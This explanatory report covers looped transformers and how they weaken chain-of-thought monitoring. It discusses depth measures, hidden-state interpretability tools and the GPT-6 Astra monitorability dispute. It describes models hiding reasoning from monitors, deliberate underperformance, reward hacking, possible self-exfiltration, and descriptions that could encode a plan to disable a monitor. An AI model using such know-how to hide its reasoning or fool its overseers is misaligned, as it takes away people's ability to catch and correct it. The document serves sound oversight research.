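Every version started from a model trained without looping, so the looped versions had to learn a new way of using their layers from relatively little data. That may have hurt their performance. But training with loops from the start doesn't clearly solve the problem. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models predicted general text less well than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

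### Adding votes to the comparison

You et al. also tried majority voting on the AIME problems, and a vote over 32 answers raised the ordinary model's score from 12.0% to 21.9%. Generating 32 answers takes five doublings of computation, so the average gain was about two points per doubling, close to the 1.79 points from writing longer answers. But the ordinary model had stopped gaining from length, while sampling could still improve its score. This fits Mirtaheri et al.'s suggestion that a chain should be long enough for the problem before extra samples are added.

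Voting and looping also worked well together. A vote over 32 answers from TaH2 scored between 27.3% and 29.3%, depending on the maximum number of loops. The version with up to two loops used about a fifth more computation per token than the ordinary model, so most of its lead probably came from better individual answers rather than the extra computation.

A tree search or a scaffold that revises its candidates could do better or worse than voting, depending on how reliably it scores them. No published study appears to compare hidden loops, written reasoning and evaluator-guided search in the same model with the same total computation. Such a comparison would have to count the evaluator's computation as well as the generator's. Including it could change the result, because scoring can take up most of the model calls, as it did in the Game of 24.

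Researchers also haven't tested the three approaches against each other on long practical plans, such as a software project with many dependent steps. These experiments mostly use mathematics problems, games and artificial networks, with answers that are easy to check. The equal-computation test used a model with 1.7 billion parameters that solved about one AIME problem in eight. The published experiments don't show whether a frontier model would gain much more from looping, or almost nothing because it already writes long and effective chains of thought.

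## What can an overseer read when the reasoning stays inside the model?

Internal looping lets a model work through intermediate steps without writing them out, so an overseer who relies on reading those steps no longer can. How much this matters depends on how much a model's text normally reveals. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that on hard enough tasks, an ordinary reasoning model has to write out some of its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise.

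### Why hard reasoning leaves a record

Their argument goes like this:

1. The most severe kinds of misbehavior, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably take careful planning.
2. Planning takes working memory, which means somewhere to keep intermediate results and build on them.
3. An ordinary transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down, so its chain of thought serves as that memory.
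4. Models learn to write from human text, so people can usually understand what they write.

If all of this holds, a *monitor*, usually another language model that reads the chain of thought, has a good chance of noticing the plan before the model acts on it. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, or obeyed instructions planted in a website, have often stated their intention plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

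A model may write out its reasoning because it has to or because it tends to, which Korbak and colleagues call *necessity* and *propensity*. The difference matters because a tendency can disappear if the model learns that someone is reading its text or if training rewards it for writing less. It is unclear how many of the known cases came from necessity, since a model could probably have planned a simple cheat without writing anything.

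Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe experiments that give better evidence for necessity. Researchers picked tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let the models succeed while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. The models struggled to do both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work, so these results apply to models without such training.

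### What the text can leave out

By this argument, some of the reasoning behind a hard task will appear in the text, but the harmful part may not. Suppose training has biased a route-planning model towards routes that pass one petrol station. Calculating the driving times takes many dependent steps, so those steps appear in the text. Subtracting two minutes from the time for any route that passes the station takes one step, which could easily fit inside a forward pass. The text would then contain a long, mostly sensible calculation with one wrong number.

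Some harmful acts need little reasoning. An AI system that already controls something important could do damage with a single bad command. Models are also getting better at reasoning within a forward pass, so fewer tasks require written reasoning.

Training can also make the text less useful. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the text readable. Rewarding text that looks harmless could be worse, because the model might learn to leave out signs of bad behavior and behave as before. Korbak and colleagues think some pressure of this kind arises even when developers reward only the final answer, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the reasoning.

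One easy way to watch for these problems is to have a capable language model rate chains of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for rating how legible the text is and how much of the reasoning it contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such checks useful for spotting obvious failures, but too weak to certify that a model's text reliably reflects its reasoning.

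### Counting the steps nobody can read

Internal looping could undermine the third step of the argument, because it lets a model do more dependent reasoning steps without writing them down. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth to measure how many such steps a model can do.

Counting layers gives a reasonable but rough measure of depth, because layers differ in how much they do and engineers don't always agree on what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network into very simple operations that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying, or apply a function to a single number. A diagram of these operations is a *circuit*, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to an output.

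The same calculation can have deep and shallow circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

An analyst finds the *opaque* serial depth of a whole system by marking the points that people can read, such as written tokens, and taking the greatest serial depth between one such point and the next.

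For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four numbers each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer, 2 steps.** The network multiplies the input by four different weights at the same time, then sets any negative results to zero.
- **Second hidden layer, 4 steps.** Each of its four numbers needs one step to multiply the earlier results by weights, two to add the four products in pairs, and one to set a negative result to zero.
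- **Output, 3 steps.** One step multiplies and two steps add.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because there could be a shallower circuit that nobody has thought of. The true depth of this network is 1, because its output is a function of a single number, made up of straight pieces, and the definition counts any such function as one operation. That shortcut doesn't work for a language model, which takes in thousands of numbers, but the published figures for language models are upper bounds too.

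Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Formula | Depth at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text accounts for few of the steps, only 340 of 11,662 at the 27B model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens.

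They also released a program that estimates the circuit's depth from a model's code in a few seconds. Its estimates are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways of making the circuit shallower.

### How depth grows in different designs

In an ordinary transformer, a chain of hidden steps ends when the model writes a token. Other designs let the chain continue. In a *recurrent network*, an older design distinct from recurrent depth, a layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next. The chain can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but not back down. With continuous thoughts, it can also go from the top layer back to the bottom, so each thought adds a complete pass through the network.

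L is the number of layers, D is the width of the hidden state, and T is the number of tokens or thoughts. The table gives the growth formula for each design and the result for 32 layers and a width of 4,096, assuming every position in the last row is a continuous thought.

| Design | Depth grows as | T = 1,024 | T = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) | 704 | 736 |
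| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 12,672 | 24,960 |
| Continuous thoughts | L T (log T + log D) | 720,896 | 1,507,328 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the growth along each row is more reliable than the comparison between rows. Doubling the length adds about 5% to the transformer's hidden depth and roughly doubles it for the other two.

Some networks that look recurrent are much shallower than the table suggests. Mamba models usually pass a hidden state from token to token, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent method, even if the software uses another, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

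Hidden states that a system saves and reuses in later conversations are the most extreme case. The system can build on them in each new conversation without turning anything into text, so the depth has no limit that can be calculated from L, D and T.

For a looped model, only the core repeats. With r loops,

depth ≈ prelude + r × core + coda,

as long as the loops don't share stored data. In the model from Geiping and colleagues, going from 4 loops to 32 multiplies the hidden depth by about 6.6. A developer can limit the increase by capping r.

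### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points the analyst treats as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. They also suggest looking at how developers trained the model, since training on human text encourages it to use words in the ordinary way.

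Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the second idea into a fixed rule in 2026. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A point in the system counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs are still the ones it learned then. A model can't gain extra symbols with no human meaning, or a hidden state that it passes on alongside the text.
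- Nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as a different kind of data, such as a coded version of its hidden states.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the outputs from later steps, because that could gradually turn them into a private code.

Continuous thoughts and full-bandwidth transformers both fail the second condition. An ordinary chain of thought passes, however much reinforcement learning the model has had.

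The rule's main attraction is that a developer can check all of this before training starts, using the model's design, the training plan and the intended way of running the model. Tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning are more direct, but they need a finished model, and by then the developer may have spent a lot of money on it.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful operations, each of which can be any function of two 32-bit numbers. One such operation can do the work of several in the earlier definition, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954, compared with 4,490. It would be a mistake to compare a figure from one method with a figure from the other. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

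L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17),

where S is the length of the text and both logarithms round up.

For the smaller Ouro model, which has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, this gives about 24 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,824 for one loop over a text of 32,768 tokens. Four loops give about 7,300. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000, so this small looped model is well within the existing range.

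Ordinary models are getting deeper only slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that number grows as the square root of training computation, and training computation grows fivefold each year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year. At that rate, depth takes between three and four years to double, whereas running all the layers twice doubles it immediately. This is why reports of a looped design in GPT-6 Astra worried people who rely on reading chains of thought.

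The rule ignores several things that affect an overseer:

- **Garbled text.** A chain of thought can drift into something nobody understands without changing the NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict it before training.
- **Borrowed skills.** A shallow model might learn to hide messages in its text by imitating a deeper one. They suggest that developers disclose when they train on the outputs of deeper models.
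- **The amount of hidden work.** A thousand deep models that exchange text have about the same depth as one of them, but could do far more unreadable work together if they exchanged hidden states. NLS depth largely misses that change, so Sheffield and colleagues propose a separate measure of total hidden computation.
- **The importance of each step.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a very high NLS depth, mostly because it repeats a small normalising calculation on 16 numbers at a time. That calculation uses no learned parameters and couldn't hide a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

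### One model, two very different depths

The choice of what counts as readable can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. The clearest example is DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, rather than writing from left to right. Longer answers use several blocks, one after another.

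Between revisions, the model passes on its current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly. This list is an average of the lists that represent possible words, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives "motorway" a probability of 70% and "ring" 30%, it passes on 0.7 times the list for "motorway" plus 0.3 times the list for "ring".

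Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways, and compared it with an ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

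The last figure assumes 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues first restricted what the model could pass between revisions. When they kept only the information from words with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. It therefore doesn't seem to need any other information the lists might contain.

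Engels and colleagues then looked at which words those were, using 800 requests from real users. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the words matched or closely resembled a word that ended up in the same place or nearby. People can read these words, which were mostly early guesses at the final text. Keeping the eight most likely words at each position also preserved performance, but many of those words made no sense in context. Engels and colleagues think the words that made no sense are probably noise, but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

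Finally, they tested how well a monitor could infer facts about a model's reasoning from its text, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But most of the answers in these tests were several blocks long, and between blocks DiffusionGemma has to rely on text as other models do. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the one set of tasks designed to reveal misbehavior, so the tests included none for the monitor to catch.

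The final text can omit important steps. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, replacing any 3 in the units place with "Gold". It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and then changed it to "Gold". An overseer could find that 3 in saved intermediate revisions, but not in the finished answer.

Redwood's rule still counts these states as unreadable, because they aren't limited to the text the model originally learned to produce. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading hidden states will fully replace chains of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues found this particular model mostly readable, but say that a different design or a lot more reinforcement learning could change that. Their finding is compatible with Redwood's rule, since a cautious rule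 for deciding what to build can reject a design that later turns out to be readable.

### Reading a loop after every pass

DiffusionGemma's states are readable partly because they are made from word probabilities. Looped models pass on raw hidden states, but some of these can be decoded too.

Cui and Ye used the final layers of Geiping and colleagues' model to decode its top-ranked answer after every loop. They conclude that looped models are a "uniquely transparent" way to use extra computation.

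That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The readings show which answer was ahead, but not why. In the delivery problem, they might show "ring road" replacing "motorway" as the leading answer after the third loop, but not the running totals of 44, 37 and 38 minutes that led to the change. The final layers are trained to predict the next token and can discard anything else in the state, including information the model needs only for later loops.

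Cui and Ye used multiple-choice questions, and say that nobody has tested larger models or open-ended tasks this way. With multiple-choice questions, the overseer also knows which answers to track, whereas a model planning a cyberattack would provide no such list. A small project published by BlueDot Impact also found answers changing from wrong to right between loops in the same model, and suggested that hidden reasoning may be easier to interpret than people feared. But its analysis was qualitative, so it adds examples more than independent confirmation.

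### Do Ouro's hidden steps match its answers better than text does?

A written chain of thought can justify, after the fact, an answer the model had already chosen. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's hidden steps are more faithful, meaning that they actually produce the answer.

Zhu and colleagues used a task in which a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They first looked at Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons in text. A simple probe could predict its eventual answer with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

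In Ouro, probes on the hidden state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict the answer after the next loop, so each loop seemed able to change the answer. Across 1,000 pairs, the answers after the second and third loops agreed 551 times, and those after the second and fourth agreed 361 times.

The changing answers show that the later loops matter, but not that the model is reasoning its way to a better answer. With only two possible answers, random guesses would agree about 500 times in 1,000, but the answers after two and four loops agreed only 361 times. A likely explanation is that the model leaned towards one answer after two loops and the other after four, whatever the questions were. An unfinished calculation could easily cause that.

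Zhu and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that requires a stronger test, changing an intermediate step to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They say they couldn't do this with Ouro's hidden steps, so they relied on observation. They also compared two models of different sizes with different training, on a task that doesn't need much reasoning.

Even a faithful hidden step helps an overseer only if someone can read it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using Ouro's early predictions to catch a bad answer before the model gives it, because those predictions closely match the final one. But on these questions, an overseer who relied on the second loop would have been wrong about the final answer 639 times out of 1,000.

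### Translating hidden states into sentences

Decoding a hidden state with the model's final layers gives the next word at best. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that produces whole descriptions. One language model reads a hidden state and describes it in text. A second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original.

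The idea is that if another model can rebuild the state from a description, the description must contain most of the information in the state. The descriptions read like plausible accounts of what the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

The method doesn't directly check whether a description is true. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what a hidden state means, so there is no correct description to compare it with. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried the information, but the two models could in principle develop a code in which ordinary words stand for something else. A description of a harmless shopping trip might then let the second model rebuild a state that encodes a plan to disable a monitor.

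Sheffield and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they don't count such text as readable. In it, a model turns its hidden state into a long description after every step, then turns the description back into a hidden state and continues from there. The model technically reasons in text, but if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, it behaves just like a model that passes the hidden state directly. Training for better performance could also make the descriptions steadily less meaningful to people.

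This objection is strongest when the text becomes part of the model's reasoning. If an overseer only uses descriptions to inspect a model, the model doesn't depend on them, so training is less likely to distort them. The overseer can then use them as leads, but would have to confirm them with other evidence. For a looped model, the descriptions would also have to work on every pass, since the same layer can hold different kinds of information in the first loop and the fourth.

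### The Jacobian lens

Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for words that a hidden state is likely to influence later. The simplest way to translate a hidden state into words is the *logit lens*, which takes a state from a middle layer and applies the network's last step, which turns hidden states into word scores. This works badly if the middle layers represent things differently from the last one. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the Jacobian lens adds a step that first carries the state forward to the end of the network.

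To build it, researchers measure how much each number in the final state changes when they slightly change each number in the middle one. They average the results over many texts to get a matrix,

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_middle),

then multiply a hidden state by J and convert the result into word scores. A high score for "motorway" means that the state would usually make the model more likely to write "motorway", now or later in the text.

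Researchers can also use the lens to edit the state by adding the direction for a word, removing it, or swapping it with the direction for another word. They can then test whether a word the lens finds has any effect by checking whether the model's behavior changes, which a probe alone can't do.

Averaging can hide a pattern that has opposite effects in different texts. If a pattern makes "motorway" more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the two effects cancel out and the lens shows nothing, even though the pattern changes the word's likelihood in every text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that the lens mostly finds single words and is most informative in the middle layers, between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

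It is unclear which layers count as the middle of a looped model. The readable layers could form one band across all the loops, form a separate band within each loop, or disappear. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) takes up this question. The paper points out that the lens comes from the network's own calculations and isn't adjusted to produce good readings, so its failure to carry information from one layer to another can reveal something about the model's design.

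A test of this kind can show whether words can be read from a loop and whether editing them changes what the model does, but not whether those words include everything important. A plan with several steps, conditions and alternatives may not reduce to a handful of separate words. For example, an overseer who finds "motorway", "bridge" and "closed" in a hidden state still has to work out whether the model plans to avoid a closed bridge or to close one.

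## What does the dispute over GPT-6 Astra show?

Internal looping became a public issue in AI safety in September 2026, when news outlets reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model. OpenAI's tests show that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to a monitor than its predecessor's. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much of that decline comes from looping, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

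### From the first report to the release

On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve the forthcoming Astra model would also make it show less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth and traces the claim to one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". *Neuralese* is a common name for reasoning in hidden states.

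Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

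OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, the company acknowledged that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. The overview doesn't mention looping.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source told The Information. Pachocki didn't deny it. |
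| Its depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki said so, but OpenAI hasn't published the calculation. |
| Its monitorability is lower than Sol's | OpenAI said so and published test results. |
| Which layers repeat, and how often | OpenAI hasn't said. |
| Looping caused the decline | Nobody has shown this. |

Astra probably uses some form of looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. They would have had little reason to say this if the model had no loops. But when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI only referred back to Pachocki's post.

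The promised details had not appeared by September 9, when Raschka (2026) still wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. OpenAI has revised its safety report on Astra several times since the release, but none of the changes it lists up to September 29 concerns the architecture.

### Why the critics see a dangerous precedent

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to feared that OpenAI had made looping respectable, and that other companies would copy it and take it further. They weren't claiming that Astra itself was unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that he would be concerned even if OpenAI went no further.

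Loops are also easier to add than layers, because they need no extra parameters. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could increase the looping until nobody could monitor the chain of thought at all. Greenblatt worried most that all or nearly all of a model's reasoning would become hidden.

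Competition could push companies toward hidden reasoning even if all of them would prefer readable models. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this a coordination problem, because hidden reasoning might give similar performance at lower cost, and a company that refused to use it could fall behind. According to Mynet, The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique.

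Adler's talk of a red line is stronger than the best-known statements on the subject. Korbak and colleagues, who include OpenAI researchers, recommended only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, calls the harm to monitoring "a significant con" of designs that reason in hidden states. It suggests that developers might turn down a small gain in capability if it made a model's written reasoning much harder to read, but adds that other considerations may override this advice.

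A developer could therefore weigh the drawbacks, decide to use a loop, and still follow both documents. The critics' better complaint is that OpenAI hasn't shown how it weighed them. The public doesn't know how much capability the loop added or how much monitorability OpenAI expected to lose.

### Why a small loop may be nothing new

The clearest statement of OpenAI's case is in Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that warned about hidden reasoning of this kind. The argument starts from the claim that developers have been adding layers for years: 48 in GPT-2, 96 in GPT-3 and, by the blog's guess, 120 in GPT-4 and 180 in Astra. If those guesses are right, Astra's 60 extra layers over GPT-4 would allow the same amount of hidden reasoning whether they were new layers or repeats of old ones, and nobody called it a breach of trust when companies made ordinary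 models deeper.

Adding loops also has practical limits. Each extra loop increases the compute needed per token, so a model with a fixed compute budget can write fewer tokens, and at some point writing more tokens is a better use of that compute. Experiments with small models suggest that this point comes early. Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it had trained with, and Schwethelm and colleagues found that running a layer four times was only about as useful as having 1.9 different layers.

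However, these limits depend on current methods. TaH2 got much more from its loops by applying them only to selected tokens, and a company with OpenAI's resources may find further improvements. OpenAI's critics can reasonably argue that these limits are not a safeguard, because many researchers are trying to remove them.

### What a factor of two settles

Suppose GPT-4 really has 120 layers and Astra runs 240, the most that Pachocki's statement allows. For a plan that takes 1,000 layers of dependent work, GPT-4 would need nine forward passes and would have to write down intermediate results eight times. Astra would need five passes and four writes. It would still have to write down intermediate results for a long plan, but about half as often. Reasoning that takes between 120 and 240 layers would no longer have to appear in the text.

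So if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra cannot think indefinitely without writing. The increase also isn't unusual for the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that the depth of ordinary models grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, which would double it over that period. If OpenAI's models followed the same trend as open ones, Astra would be about this deep without any looping.

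OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use the ratio between the two models to work out Astra's absolute depth. GPT-4 is also the wrong baseline for explaining the recent decline, because OpenAI measured that decline against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is about as deep as GPT-4, depth could have doubled between Sol and Astra.

What Pachocki's statement rules out also depends on what he counted. A full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its hidden state from one token to the next, has an ordinary depth for each token but can build up a hidden chain thousands of layers long. Sheffield and colleagues take his statement as an informal use of opaque serial depth, the longest computation between two readable points. On that reading, the statement rules out a full-bandwidth transformer, but it doesn't if he was counting layers per token.

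The statement applies only to OpenAI's "present frontier models", and later ones could loop more. Anyone who accepts the argument that small loops are harmless would need a way to tell when a loop is no longer small.

### How far monitorability fell

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's full safety report, describes tests of how well a second model could work out what Astra had done. This monitor generally did worse with Astra than with Sol when it could read only the chain of thought, and it also did worse when it could read the actions and outputs too. When it could see only the actions and outputs, it did better with Astra, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks in the tests.

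Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence the monitor needed. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words and less tendency to do so. Korbak and colleagues said monitoring depends on both that need and that tendency.

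OpenAI also tested how well models avoid detection when told to. Astra succeeded more often than Sol, including when told to do badly on a test on purpose. Monitors that could read its actions were much better at catching sabotage than those that read only the chain of thought, but they were unreliable at catching deliberate underperformance. On tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning, it failed to hide that reasoning from a monitor with full access. The argument that hard reasoning leaves a record therefore still holds for Astra, but fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

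Another measure, *controllability*, is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Developers want it to be low because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. In chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

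OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because Astra behaved better than Sol in its tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol 73. But OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the chain of thought, so a model that revealed less there could get fewer flags without behaving better.

Tests of what the model does are more convincing here. In simulated workplaces, with no added instructions about asking for permission, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in an unwanted outcome such as an unauthorised payment or leaked data, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. Even these results have a weakness, because Astra's output often expresses suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low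 rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way.

### Architecture, capability or training

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability "are not differentially due to any architectural changes". It is also fairly confident that training didn't put significant direct pressure on what the chain of thought contained, but it is still investigating the cause. The statement about architecture covers only controllability, though readers could easily take it to cover the whole decline in monitorability. Pachocki made a broader claim, that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

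The best argument for looping as a cause is how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and made them answer at once. It then estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a problem takes humans if the model solves problems of that length half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and remembered the answers, which could have inflated the estimate. The Institute also had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could use this ability to evade a monitor.

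*Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, an online post, describes an independent test that largely avoids this problem because most of its 19 tasks use newly generated questions. In one question, the model starts with 12 and applies six rules in order. The first subtracts 9 if the number is above 10 and doubles it otherwise. The other five each halve the number if it is even and add a given amount if it is odd. Astra gave the right answer immediately, and none of the next 35 models did.

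Across the whole set, Astra's odds of solving a problem were about 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable had a 50% chance of solving a problem, Astra would have about a 90% chance. Astra could do about 7.2 dependent steps of arithmetic half the time, compared with 4.1 for the runners-up. Contamination could still have inflated the Institute's figure, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the jump.

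Astra's strengths also fit looping. It was far ahead of the other top models on tasks with many steps, but no better at recalling obscure facts. Zhu and colleagues found the same split in small looped models, where looping helped the models use knowledge but not store it. The post's author thinks looping is very likely the cause but calls this "unproven". Language models did much of the research, some results depend on the author's choices, and Astra differs from other companies' models in training data and methods as well as in design.

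Even if a model's depth can at most double, its ability can improve by much more. Models use only a small part of their depth, since one with 100 layers can't do anything close to 100 steps of arithmetic. Going from 4.1 steps to 7.2 is less than a doubling, but it can turn a problem that a model almost always fails into one it usually solves. Knowing which tasks a model can finish without writing out its steps is more useful to an overseer than knowing how many layers it has.

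These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement about architecture, but whether they do depends on the word "differentially". Looping may make a model better at predicting text in general, and better models may be more controllable. An equally good model without loops would then have changed just as much, so OpenAI could truthfully say the architecture made no special difference, even if looping made Astra so good.

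Controllability and hidden reasoning may also have separate causes. The post's author tested 34 open models and found almost no link between the two (a rank correlation of 0.10), but OpenAI found that they rose together in its own models. OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability grew especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. This suggests that training is a cause, though a looped network might also learn more from the same training.

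The most direct way to settle this would be to train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare their monitorability at the same level of general ability. If the looped model were less monitorable, general ability couldn't explain the difference. OpenAI could do this on a small scale, and may already have. Running Astra with fewer loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because stopping a looped model early can leave its calculations unfinished, as it did in Ouro.

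If looping caused most of the decline in monitorability, developers could recover most of it by leaving the loops out. If any sufficiently capable model can do this much reasoning without writing it out, keeping ordinary transformers would only delay the problem, and overseers would need tools that don't rely on the chain of thought. OpenAI says it is looking into several such tools, including monitors that read hidden states.

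### What developers could disclose

A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies could publish so that outsiders don't have to rely on leaks and posts on X. It asks for three kinds of information:

- **Depth.** Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures. They would also say whether their models exchange hidden states with one another.
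- **Monitorability.** They would share their test results and let outside experts run their own tests, for example every six months. Ideally, the tests would include models trained to hide their reasoning, since a model that is only asked to hide it might not try its hardest.
- **Policy.** They would explain which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

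The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research points out that a company loses less if it abandons a bad design early.

Companies could disclose a model's depth without publishing its design by giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated in the same way for both. Pachocki's statement had nearly this form, but it used a secret model for the comparison. The evaluator wouldn't need to see the design either, because it could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Redwood Research accepts that companies would still have to share some intellectual property.

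Measuring depth alone could miss a change in how a model uses its layers, so Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. It would be a warning sign if a new design raised ability without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict, and Astra would probably have shown that sign.

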